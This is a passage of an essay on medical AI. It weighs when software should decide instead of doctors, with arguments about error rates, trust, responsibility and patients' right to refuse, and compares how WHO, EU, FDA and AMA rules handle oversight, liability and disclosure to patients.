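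Both sides can find support in how the officers responded to the tool's most serious warnings. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 of these warnings and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel thought their choice was justified in only 28%. Emanuel and colleagues could fairly say that patients would have done better if the officers had followed the advice. But 4% of the warnings were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and those would have gone straight to the patient if no officer had been present. The panel also had not met the patients.

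The trial didn't test AI alone, and in many visits it couldn't have. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that she would normally have missed an infant's heart defect, and credited the tool with the discovery. But she found the defect by hearing an abnormal sound through a stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed it.

### The argument for letting the software decide

Put as a series of steps, the case for substitution is simple:

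1. On some task, the software makes fewer harmful errors than a doctor alone.
2. It also makes fewer than a doctor who reviews its output and may overrule it.
3. Fewer harmful errors mean less harm to patients.
4. It is wrong to insist on an arrangement that harms patients more, unless something else outweighs the harm.

So the software should decide unless something outweighs the harm. The second step of this argument matters more than the first, though people who want a human in every decision usually dispute the first. If a doctor's review removed errors and never added any, accuracy and oversight would not conflict, however good the software became.

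Whether review helps depends on three quantities. Let e be the share of cases the software gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the doctor corrects, and s the share of correct outputs that the doctor spoils. Review lowers the number of errors when e × c is greater than (1 − e) × s, which rearranges to:

s < c × e / (1 − e)

Suppose the doctor corrects half of the software's errors.

| Software's error rate | Review helps only if the doctor spoils fewer than |
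|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% of correct outputs |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

A doctor reviewing software's outputs might correct half of the wrong ones and wrongly change 4% of the correct ones. Among 1,000 patients, if the software is wrong about 100, the doctor corrects 50 errors and adds 36. If an improved version is wrong about only 50, the same doctor corrects 25 errors and adds 38, so the review now adds more errors than it corrects, even though the doctor hasn't become any worse.

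The formula counts all errors equally. A doctor who catches a fatal overdose but adds two needless blood tests has improved matters, so a hospital would need to weigh errors by their harm, as it should when setting a threshold. Meehl's exception also suggests a compromise between reviewing every decision and reviewing none. A hospital could let doctors overrule the software only when they can name a fact it didn't have. This should prevent many needless overrides and keep most of the useful ones, though the studies described here did not test it.

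For general diagnosis, nobody has yet established the second step with real patients. It is more plausible for a narrow task such as the autonomous eye test, because the doctor would look at the same photograph and have few facts to add. Even if the software is more accurate, four objections remain, and they differ in how much they depend on its errors.

### One error, many patients

Doctors make different mistakes, while every copy of a model may make the same one. Suppose a model misses every patient with an unusual form of a disease, and each doctor misses 30% of them. The model can still be more accurate overall, because few patients have that form. But if one of these patients sees two doctors who judge independently, the chance that both miss it is only 9% (0.3 × 0.3), whereas a second hospital with the same model would give the same wrong answer as the first.

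A defender of substitution can reply that the harm to patients depends on how many errors are made, not on how alike they are. A shared error is also easier to fix. The developer of the American cost score removed most of its racial disparity by changing what the score predicted, whereas nobody can update thousands of doctors at once. This is a good reply when someone finds the error and acts on it, but that isn't guaranteed. Some hospitals kept using Epic's first sepsis model for years after the Michigan study.

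Greater average accuracy doesn't answer the objection, because an average doesn't show whether the same people are misclassified every time. But hospitals could address this problem without giving doctors a veto over every output. ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 cases in which mixed groups of doctors and language models were more accurate than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. A hospital could get some of this benefit by having doctors diagnose a sample of patients independently and using a different model for second opinions.

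### Choices that depend on the patient's values

In *Computer Knows Best?* (2019), the ethicist Rosalind McDougall objected to systems that rank treatments by a goal the patient didn't choose. Her example was Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments by length of life. A patient who would give up some months of life to avoid severe side effects would see the wrong treatment at the top. McDougall wanted designers to make such systems "value-flexible", so that each patient's priorities could change the ranking. She did not conclude that hospitals should reject them.

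Ezio Di Nucci replied in *Should We Be Afraid of Medical AI?* (2019) that McDougall had confused advice with decisions. Watson supplied evidence about treatments, but the patient and doctor still chose which one to use. He also thought that machine learning could make treatment more personal, since it can draw on data about many similar patients.

Di Nucci's distinction is a good defence of using software as an adviser, but it counts against letting software replace clinicians in choosing treatments. If the software's ranking takes effect without further discussion, it is a decision rather than advice. AMIE's higher score for following guidelines illustrates the problem, because a patient who wants fewer tablets may reasonably prefer a plan that departs from the guideline, and that plan would score worse on a test that rewards adherence.

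The best reply in favour of replacing doctors is that software could ask patients what they care about, perhaps more patiently than a busy doctor, and that doctors also impose their own values. Both points are fair, and they show that the patient, rather than a doctor, should make these choices.

Better accuracy weakens this objection the least of the four. More accurate software can give a woman a better estimate of the chance that her tumour is malignant, say 20%, but it can't calculate from the data how much risk she should accept to avoid major surgery. Rajiva Gupta, a physician in India, writes in the Hindustan Times article that automating diagnosis "cannot decide whether treatment is affordable, tolerable, or even wanted".

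### Trust and care

In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, argues that physicians have to stay in the loop, and asks whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them. This is a weak argument, because many people would want whatever was most likely to keep them alive.

Joshua Hatherley gives a reason not to let the more accurate machine decide in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020). He distinguishes relying on something, as we rely on a bridge, from trusting a person, who can care about our interests and can betray us. In his view, software can be reliable but not trustworthy, because it has no attitude towards the patient. He argues that if doctors have to defer to it, patients will depend more and more on something they can't trust, and their relationship with their doctors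 will suffer.

Patients already rely on laboratory machines without trusting them, and are glad to have them. They may also have good reason to prefer reliable software to a kind doctor who is often wrong. A hospital could also let software make the diagnosis and have a doctor explain it, answer questions and stay with a frightened patient. The American cardiologist Eric Topol hoped for something similar in *Deep Medicine* (2019), arguing that AI could give doctors back the time to care for people.

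In *High Hopes for "Deep Medicine"?* (2020), Robert Sparrow and Hatherley argue that the people who pay for health care will usually want doctors to use any time AI saves to see more patients rather than spend longer with each one. This is an economic prediction that evidence could prove wrong. The Kenyan trial can't test it, because the tool checked the officers' work and didn't take any of it over. The median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool, and patients were equally satisfied.

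Hatherley's objection would apply even if the software were perfectly accurate, because it is about trust rather than errors. How much weight it deserves depends on the task. Few people want a relationship with whoever reads their retinal photograph, but someone deciding whether to stop chemotherapy may want to talk to a person who knows them. If the software prevents deaths, only a severe loss of trust would outweigh that, and a health service can often avoid the loss by having clinicians discuss the results and decisions with patients.

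### Who answers for the error

Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper on machines that learn. The developer of such a machine can't foresee each output, and a doctor who has no part in the decision can't control it, so Matthias argued that there may be nobody we can fairly blame.

The responsibility gap looks smaller when responsibility is divided into separate tasks. Somebody should compensate the patient, explain what happened and stop it from happening again, but none of this requires anyone to be guilty. The maker of the autonomous eye test accepted liability in advance, whether or not anyone could have foreseen the error. A hospital's managers may be unable to explain why a network cleared one patient, but they can explain why they bought it, what error rate they accepted and whether they checked its results.

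Blame is harder to assign, because an unforeseeable error may leave nobody at fault, and an injured patient may feel that as a further wrong. But medicine already includes harms that are nobody's fault, such as a rare reaction to a properly tested drug. John Danaher argued in a 2022 paper that some gaps in responsibility may even be welcome, because delegating a tragic choice to a machine can spare people a heavy moral burden. That might comfort a doctor who has to choose between two patients, but it would do little for the patient who is not chosen, who could still reasonably ask who designed the rule.

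Putting a doctor back into the process doesn't necessarily settle who is responsible for the machine's errors. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. A doctor who has 20 seconds to approve each output is in this position.

If the software is more accurate, the responsibility gap is a poor reason to keep it from deciding, because patients would suffer more injuries just so that someone could be blamed for them. The gap does justify waiting until somebody has agreed to compensate injured patients, explain errors and correct them. Axios reports that liability for AI errors remains largely unaddressed, so for most systems nobody has agreed to this yet.

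### A right to refuse

Suppose a system makes fewer harmful errors than a doctor does, whether or not the doctor uses it. Suppose also that auditors look for shared mistakes, patients make the decisions that depend on their values, and someone is accountable for any harm. A hospital would then have good reason to let the system decide by default, but some patients might still object.

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue in *The Right to Refuse Diagnostics and Treatment Planning by Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that patients should be able to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning. They give three reasons: doctors help patients form preferences and act on them, AI systems may be biased and hard to understand, and a patient may have rational concerns about AI's effects on health care and society, even if AI would serve that patient well.

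Better accuracy weakens the second reason if researchers have shown it for people like the patient, but it leaves the other two largely intact. Patients may already refuse life-saving treatment without having to prove that the refusal is medically wise, so it would be odd if they couldn't also refuse the use of a program.

However, refusing an operation requires nothing from anyone else, while refusing an AI diagnosis usually means asking for a doctor's time. Where doctors are scarce, as in Kenya or the Thai eye clinics, that time comes from other patients. In some systems, a patient can't opt out alone. Someone on the British liver list, for example, must be scored to be compared with everyone else. The right to refuse is therefore strongest where a human alternative exists and using it doesn't make anyone else wait longer. Elsewhere, a patient who refuses might have to accept a longer wait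 or a less accurate diagnosis.

By the same reasoning, a patient could reasonably refuse a doctor's review and ask for the software's output as it stands, if the software is more accurate alone and the review adds errors. Ploug and Holm's first reason supports giving the doctor a role in that conversation, but not the right to overrule the patient.

A right to refuse also depends on doctors who can still diagnose without AI. If deskilling turns out to be real, their unaided diagnoses will get worse as fewer patients ask for them. A hospital that promises a human alternative would have to keep some doctors in practice, and patients who are content with the software would share the cost.

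## What laws and professional codes fix in advance

A patient's right to refuse AI means little unless a rule obliges the hospital to respect it. Health agencies, legislatures and medical associations have written many ethical rules for medical AI, although critics often complain that none are set in advance. To see whether these rules settle what matters when a system misclassifies someone, one can check whether each text specifies what error rate is tolerable, who may override the system, what the person overseeing it must be able to do, who is told, and who is liable.

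Some laws cover only part of this problem, and only for one kind of decision. Section 1557 bans discrimination through decision tools, California's SB 1120 allows only licensed professionals to deny care, and Utah's waiver shields clinicians whose names appear on prescriptions renewed by AI. The texts below are meant to apply much more widely.

### Principles from the WHO and the AMA

The World Health Organization's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2021) sets out six principles: protect autonomy, promote well-being and safety, ensure transparency, foster accountability, ensure equity, and favour systems that are responsive and sustainable. The principles are voluntary, so a government or company that ignores them faces no penalty.

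The WHO's clearest answer is about overriding, where Gitau quotes its autonomy principle as requiring that "the final decision should remain with humans". But it isn't obvious which decision is final. When the autonomous eye test clears a patient, no clinician has judged the photograph, though the patient and their doctor still decide what to do next. The test therefore complies with the principle if the final decision is about treatment, but not if it is the diagnosis.

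The WHO's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models (systems that handle text, images and other data) asks developers to design them for well-defined tasks with the necessary accuracy and reliability, and asks governments to require independent audits of widely used models after release. It sets no numerical threshold for accuracy, which is reasonable for an international body because a miss rate that is tolerable on a well-staffed ward may be dangerous in a clinic with no doctor. Someone closer to the patient then has to set the threshold, but the guidance doesn't specify who. The WHO also wants people harmed by an algorithm's decision to have a way to question it and obtain redress, but it doesn't settle who pays.

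The AMA published its framework with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026. According to Axios, the framework describes physicians' enduring responsibilities as "remarkably stable" and lists human connection, clinical judgement and stewardship of the technology among them. It describes the doctor's role more than it sets limits on software, and Axios mentions no error rate or liability rule in it. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that simply performing a diagnostic test isn't the practice of medicine. If he is right, reserving medicine for physicians doesn't settle which tests software may perform alone, and most of the disagreement between the AMA and its critics is about that question.

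The AMA can't force a hospital to follow its framework. A voluntary code can still matter in court, because judges and juries often consider professional standards when deciding whether a doctor was negligent.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and it has the most detailed rules on oversight. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this must be able to:

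- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse the output"
- stop the system safely.

Providers only have to make these things possible, "as appropriate and proportionate". A company might argue that a warning about automation bias in the manual is enough, although 20 hours of training did not reliably protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias, and they discuss how hard the duty is to enforce. An inspector can check that a warning exists, but can hardly check whether a radiologist was aware of her own bias. Regulators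 would learn more by asking hospitals how many planted errors their reviewers catch.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the duties that the EU AI Act imposes in addition to human oversight, including risk management, data governance, record keeping and accuracy. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which providers must declare in the instructions. A hospital will therefore know what error rate the provider claims, but the Act sets no maximum rate.

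Hospitals also have duties as "deployers". Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months. "Necessary support" ought to include enough time to review each case, but the article sets no limit on how many cases one person may review and leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources.

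The EU AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, but only if the system is listed in Annex III. That list includes emergency triage systems and tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services. Most medical AI falls under Annex I instead, as a regulated product, so this duty does not cover it. A hospital would therefore have to tell a patient that software had set her place in the emergency queue, but the Act would not require it to tell her that software had read her scan.

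Gitau notes that the Act doesn't resolve how responsibility is divided when a clinician and a system reach a decision together. Injured patients have to rely on other laws, such as the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt. The Directive treats software as a product, so a maker can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. The patient must still generally prove that the software was defective, and a single miss may not be enough proof if the system's instructions include a warning that it will miss some cases.

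### Which date applies to medical devices

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law known as the omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* both give these dates. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

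The high-risk duties for medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, explains that a device with AI counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Most devices with AI need this assessment, though makers may certify some low-risk ones themselves. Emergency triage software could fall under both annexes, so the earlier date may apply. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design later changes significantly, so an alarm that a hospital installs now could remain exempt for years.

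Until then, hospitals and makers have the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires makers to provide clinical evidence and show that a device carries only "acceptable risks when weighed against the benefits to the patient". This is a better standard than accuracy alone because it accounts for harm, but the maker and the assessor decide how the risks and benefits balance.

The duties may change again before they start. Device makers wanted AI rules to apply to them only through device law, and lawmakers refused, although Steptoe reports that machinery makers got such an arrangement. The European Commission had already proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for medical AI. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing overlapping requirements, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi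 dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. Its position isn't law, but hospitals preparing for Article 26 can't be sure they will have to follow it.

### Product-by-product review in the United States

The FDA mostly reviews devices one at a time. Before a company can sell a device that carries more than a low risk, it usually has to show that the device is reasonably safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This process can set numerical thresholds, such as those for the eye test's sensitivity and specificity. Those thresholds don't help in judging a sepsis alarm, because a missed case causes different harm and has a different chance of being caught later.

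Some decision-support software avoids this review because, under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, it isn't a device if it meets several conditions. It must advise health professionals rather than patients, it must not analyse medical images, and it must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The last condition comes close to a definition of human oversight, but it only requires that review be possible, so a product can qualify even if no doctor ever checks its reasoning.

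The FDA's guidance explains how the agency interprets that law, but is not binding. The 2022 version treated software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device. A January 2026 revision was more permissive towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one option makes clinical sense. The FDA has not always enforced its published positions, since hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's alarms years before the agency first cleared a continuous AI sepsis monitor.

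Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths that a device may have contributed to. No general FDA rule requires anyone to tell the patient that AI was involved, and state law and the courts mostly determine compensation.

### Federal plans for more autonomous systems

Neither the FDA nor any state licensing board allows a fully autonomous AI to practise medicine, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*. The eye test has a narrower role, answering one question about one disease. Federal officials want to change the rules and are discussing how to regulate independent AI doctors. They also plan to offer more than $50 million in research awards for conversational software that can deliver heart care, and the FDA has created a fast track for digital health products, including chatbots. Amy Gleason, an adviser to the health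 secretary, compares the change to self-driving cars' move from test tracks to cities, which took decades.

These are mostly plans, and they leave all five questions open so far. The main argument for them is the shortage of doctors. Martin Varsavsky, whose company Certuma wants to offer the first FDA-approved independent AI physician, says that half of American counties have no practising cardiologist. The business and the rule-making are closely connected. One of Certuma's main funders, Joe Lonsdale, is also behind the Cicero Institute, which is promoting a bill to let states run pilots like Utah's. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, expects such pilots to produce valuable data. He also expects that people will at some point trust AI too much, and that some patients will probably die as a result.

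Axios reports that in August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper that considered assessing generative AI devices in much the same way as physicians. The value of this approach would depend on which part of a doctor's assessment the agency copies. Language models already pass medical exams, but an exam would be a poor guide, since the models that Bean and colleagues tested did far better alone than with people using them. Supervised practice with real patients would reveal more. The FDA would also have to decide when an update changes the software enough to require a new assessment, a problem that doesn't arise with doctors.

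### The answers side by side

| | WHO guidance | EU AI Act and device law | FDA rules | AMA framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | No | Yes, but AI Act duties for devices start in August 2028 | Statutes yes, guidance no | No |
| Tolerable error rate | "Necessary" accuracy, no figure | Maker declares accuracy, no maximum | Judged for each product | None reported |
| Who may override | Humans make the final decision | People the hospital assigns | No general rule | Physicians keep clinical judgement |
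| What the overseer must be able to do | Stay in control of medical decisions | Understand, interpret, override, stop, and know about automation bias | Review the basis for advice, if the software is to avoid device rules | Act as steward of the technology |
| Who is told | The public, through published information | Maker and authorities after serious incidents, patients only for Annex III systems | Maker or FDA after device-related deaths | None reported |
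| Who is liable | Redress, but nobody named | Not settled by the AI Act, sometimes the maker under product law | Left to courts and states | Axios calls AI liability largely unaddressed |

Rules for overseeing medical AI therefore do exist, but the complaint that nothing is set in advance is largely right about how much error is tolerable. Liability law also exists, but most of it was not written for decisions that a person and a program make together.

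### A patient whom the alarm missed

Suppose a European hospital buys a new sepsis alarm after August 2028, when the strictest of these texts will apply. The maker declares that the alarm catches 60% of cases. One night a patient becomes feverish and a little confused. His nurse has seven other patients, sees no alert and decides that a doctor can examine him in the morning. By then he is in septic shock, and he dies.

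The alarm's miss may not have broken any rule on accuracy. The maker had stated the alarm's 60% sensitivity in the instructions, and an assessor must have accepted that its benefits outweighed its risks. But the hospital may never have discussed whether 60% was enough for a ward where nurses take a silent alarm as a sign that the patient is well.

The nurse was free to call a doctor. But Article 14 gives overseers the power to disregard or reverse an output, and nothing appeared on the screen. A score below the threshold still seems to count as an output, because the software calculated it, but the nurse would have had to disregard a number she never saw. She may not have been the overseer, since the hospital could have assigned that job to a specialist who reviews the alarm's statistics once a month.

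The WHO's principle that humans make the final decision doesn't help either, because a human did make it. Nor does the AMA's framework, which is about physicians, because no physician was involved until morning.

The alarm is a medical device and not an Annex III system, so the Act doesn't require anyone to tell the family about it. The hospital must inform the maker if it identifies a serious incident, but staff may regard the death as an ordinary late diagnosis. It is also unclear whether a miss within the declared rate counts as an incident. If the family asks questions a year later, the hospital may have deleted the alarm's logs, unless another law required it to keep them longer.

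Nobody has settled in advance who pays damages when the system misses a case. The maker can point to the declared miss rate, the hospital to the nurse's decision, and the nurse to the alarm her employer told her to use. The nurse is the easiest to blame, although she had the least control over the system.

In an American hospital today, the family might have even less information. If the FDA had never reviewed the alarm, there might be no official record of how often it was expected to miss a case.

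The hospital could easily have closed part of this gap itself by requiring nurses to call a doctor for certain signs, whether or not the alarm had sounded, and by showing on the screen how many cases the alarm misses. None of the four sets of texts forbids these measures, but none clearly requires them.

### Who should write the rules, and when

These gaps may exist because general principles have to be vague to cover every system. Defenders of such principles can reply that even vague ones protect people who have no bargaining power. A ban on discrimination, for example, applies before a product exists, without patients having to negotiate for it. But principles also conflict, and a list of them doesn't show which should give way. *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics* (Lozano, 2026) discusses a proposal by Lysaght and colleagues for balancing principles, which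 they apply to software that predicts who will survive intensive care. On this view, the software is legitimate if its main purpose is to spare patients burdensome treatment that won't help. If the main purpose is to save money, patients and their families are right to worry. But the same score serves both purposes, and an outsider can't easily tell which is the main one.

Lozano prefers to start from discourse ethics, a theory developed by the German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas. It holds that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could approve it in a fair discussion. Habermas adds that they must be able to accept, without coercion, the foreseeable effects of everyone following the rule. The discussion is fair if everyone affected may take part, question any claim, make new claims and express their needs, and nobody pressures them into silence.

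For the sepsis alarm, this would bring nurses, doctors, former patients, families and the maker together before anyone chose a threshold. Nurses know how many false alarms they can answer in a night, and families can say how much worse a missed case is than a needless blood test, neither of which is in the maker's data. Lozano argues that such a process avoids paternalism because technical experts no longer decide alone for everyone else.

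The theory has serious difficulties, some of which its founders recognised. Apel accepted that ideal conditions for discussion rarely exist. The next patient with sepsis can't attend, so somebody has to speak for him. The software's maker will also know far more about it than anyone else present. Agreement may be impossible when care is scarce, since a younger and an older patient waiting for the same liver can each have a good reason to reject the rule that favours the other. Habermas can reply that they need only be able to accept a rule, even if they don't. But then someone, probably an expert again, has to judge what they could reasonably accept.

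Lozano's approach also starts from the fixed principle that humans should supervise AI. Patients in a fair discussion might well agree, but they might prefer unsupervised software if a trial had shown that it led to fewer deaths. A process that rules out this option beforehand has already decided one of the main questions.

The third approach is to approve one system at a time, as the FDA and Utah do. It can use evidence about the actual product, and it is the only one of the three that has regularly produced numbers. But usually only the company and the regulator take part in the decision. Utah's licensing board learned about Doctronic's pilot after the launch, and patients had no obvious part in choosing the terms. An approval also decides little about the next product.

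Much of the dispute comes from treating all five questions alike. Who compensates an injured patient doesn't depend on how a network classifies a scan, so a legislature can decide it in advance for every system. A tolerable error rate varies with the product and the setting, and can't be set until there is evidence. People who may suffer either kind of error should then help decide how to weigh a miss against a false alarm, because accuracy studies can't determine that. British patient groups influenced the planned changes to the liver score in this way, but only after it had been used to rank people for seven years.

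### Telling patients that AI was used

Many ethicists think that clinicians who use AI must tell the patient. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, rejects this for software that advises a clinician and doesn't change after approval. He answers four arguments:

| Argument for telling patients | Hatherley's reply |
|---|---|
| AI brings risks such as bias and poor performance in new hospitals | Fix a risky system or don't use it. Doctors don't have to disclose their own biases |
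| Patients can't refuse AI they don't know about | A right to refuse anything that raises rational concerns is far too broad and would be impractical once AI is built into scanners |
| Many patients would decide differently if they knew | People also react to irrelevant facts. In a homophobic society, this reasoning would make gay doctors disclose their sexuality |
| The system's built-in values may displace the patient's | Textbooks contain values too, and the clinician still discusses the options |

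He adds that disclosure could harm patients by giving hospitals and developers an excuse. A hospital could put a line about AI in its admission form and later claim that patients had accepted the risk. The worry is realistic because Doctronic tried to disclaim malpractice in its terms of service.

Hatherley's reply about values is weaker. It assumes that clinicians know what values a system contains and treat its output as one source among many. The pathologists had already judged the images themselves, yet they moved nearly halfway towards the AI's estimate, and few textbooks have that much influence on a particular case. His argument also doesn't cover software that acts alone, because no clinician discusses the options.

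The Council of Europe's *Potential impact of AI on the doctor-patient relationship* accepts that doctors consult charts and models without mentioning them, but suggests that software that interprets a scan may be more like another expert. It considers disclosure under the Oviedo Convention, a treaty that requires informed consent to treatment in the countries that have ratified it. It says that, at a minimum, a system that deals directly with patients should identify itself as artificial.

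According to the same report, many hospitals class tools that score patients' risk or plan their discharge as administrative, and so avoid telling patients about them. Yet some ask for explicit consent before using a system that identifies patients at risk of dying within 48 hours. The dispute over nH Predict, a tool for planning discharge, shows that classing a tool as administrative is a poor guide to whether patients would want to know about it.

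The debate is mostly about what to tell patients before treatment. For a routine scan that a radiologist also reads, Hatherley is probably right that a notice adds little. Telling patients or their families matters more after a serious injury or a refusal of care. The family of the man whose sepsis the alarm missed can't ask for its logs or question its threshold if they don't know there was an alarm. A duty to tell them then would not require any patient to accept a risk in advance, and it would make it harder for the hospital and the alarm's maker to avoid answering for what happened.
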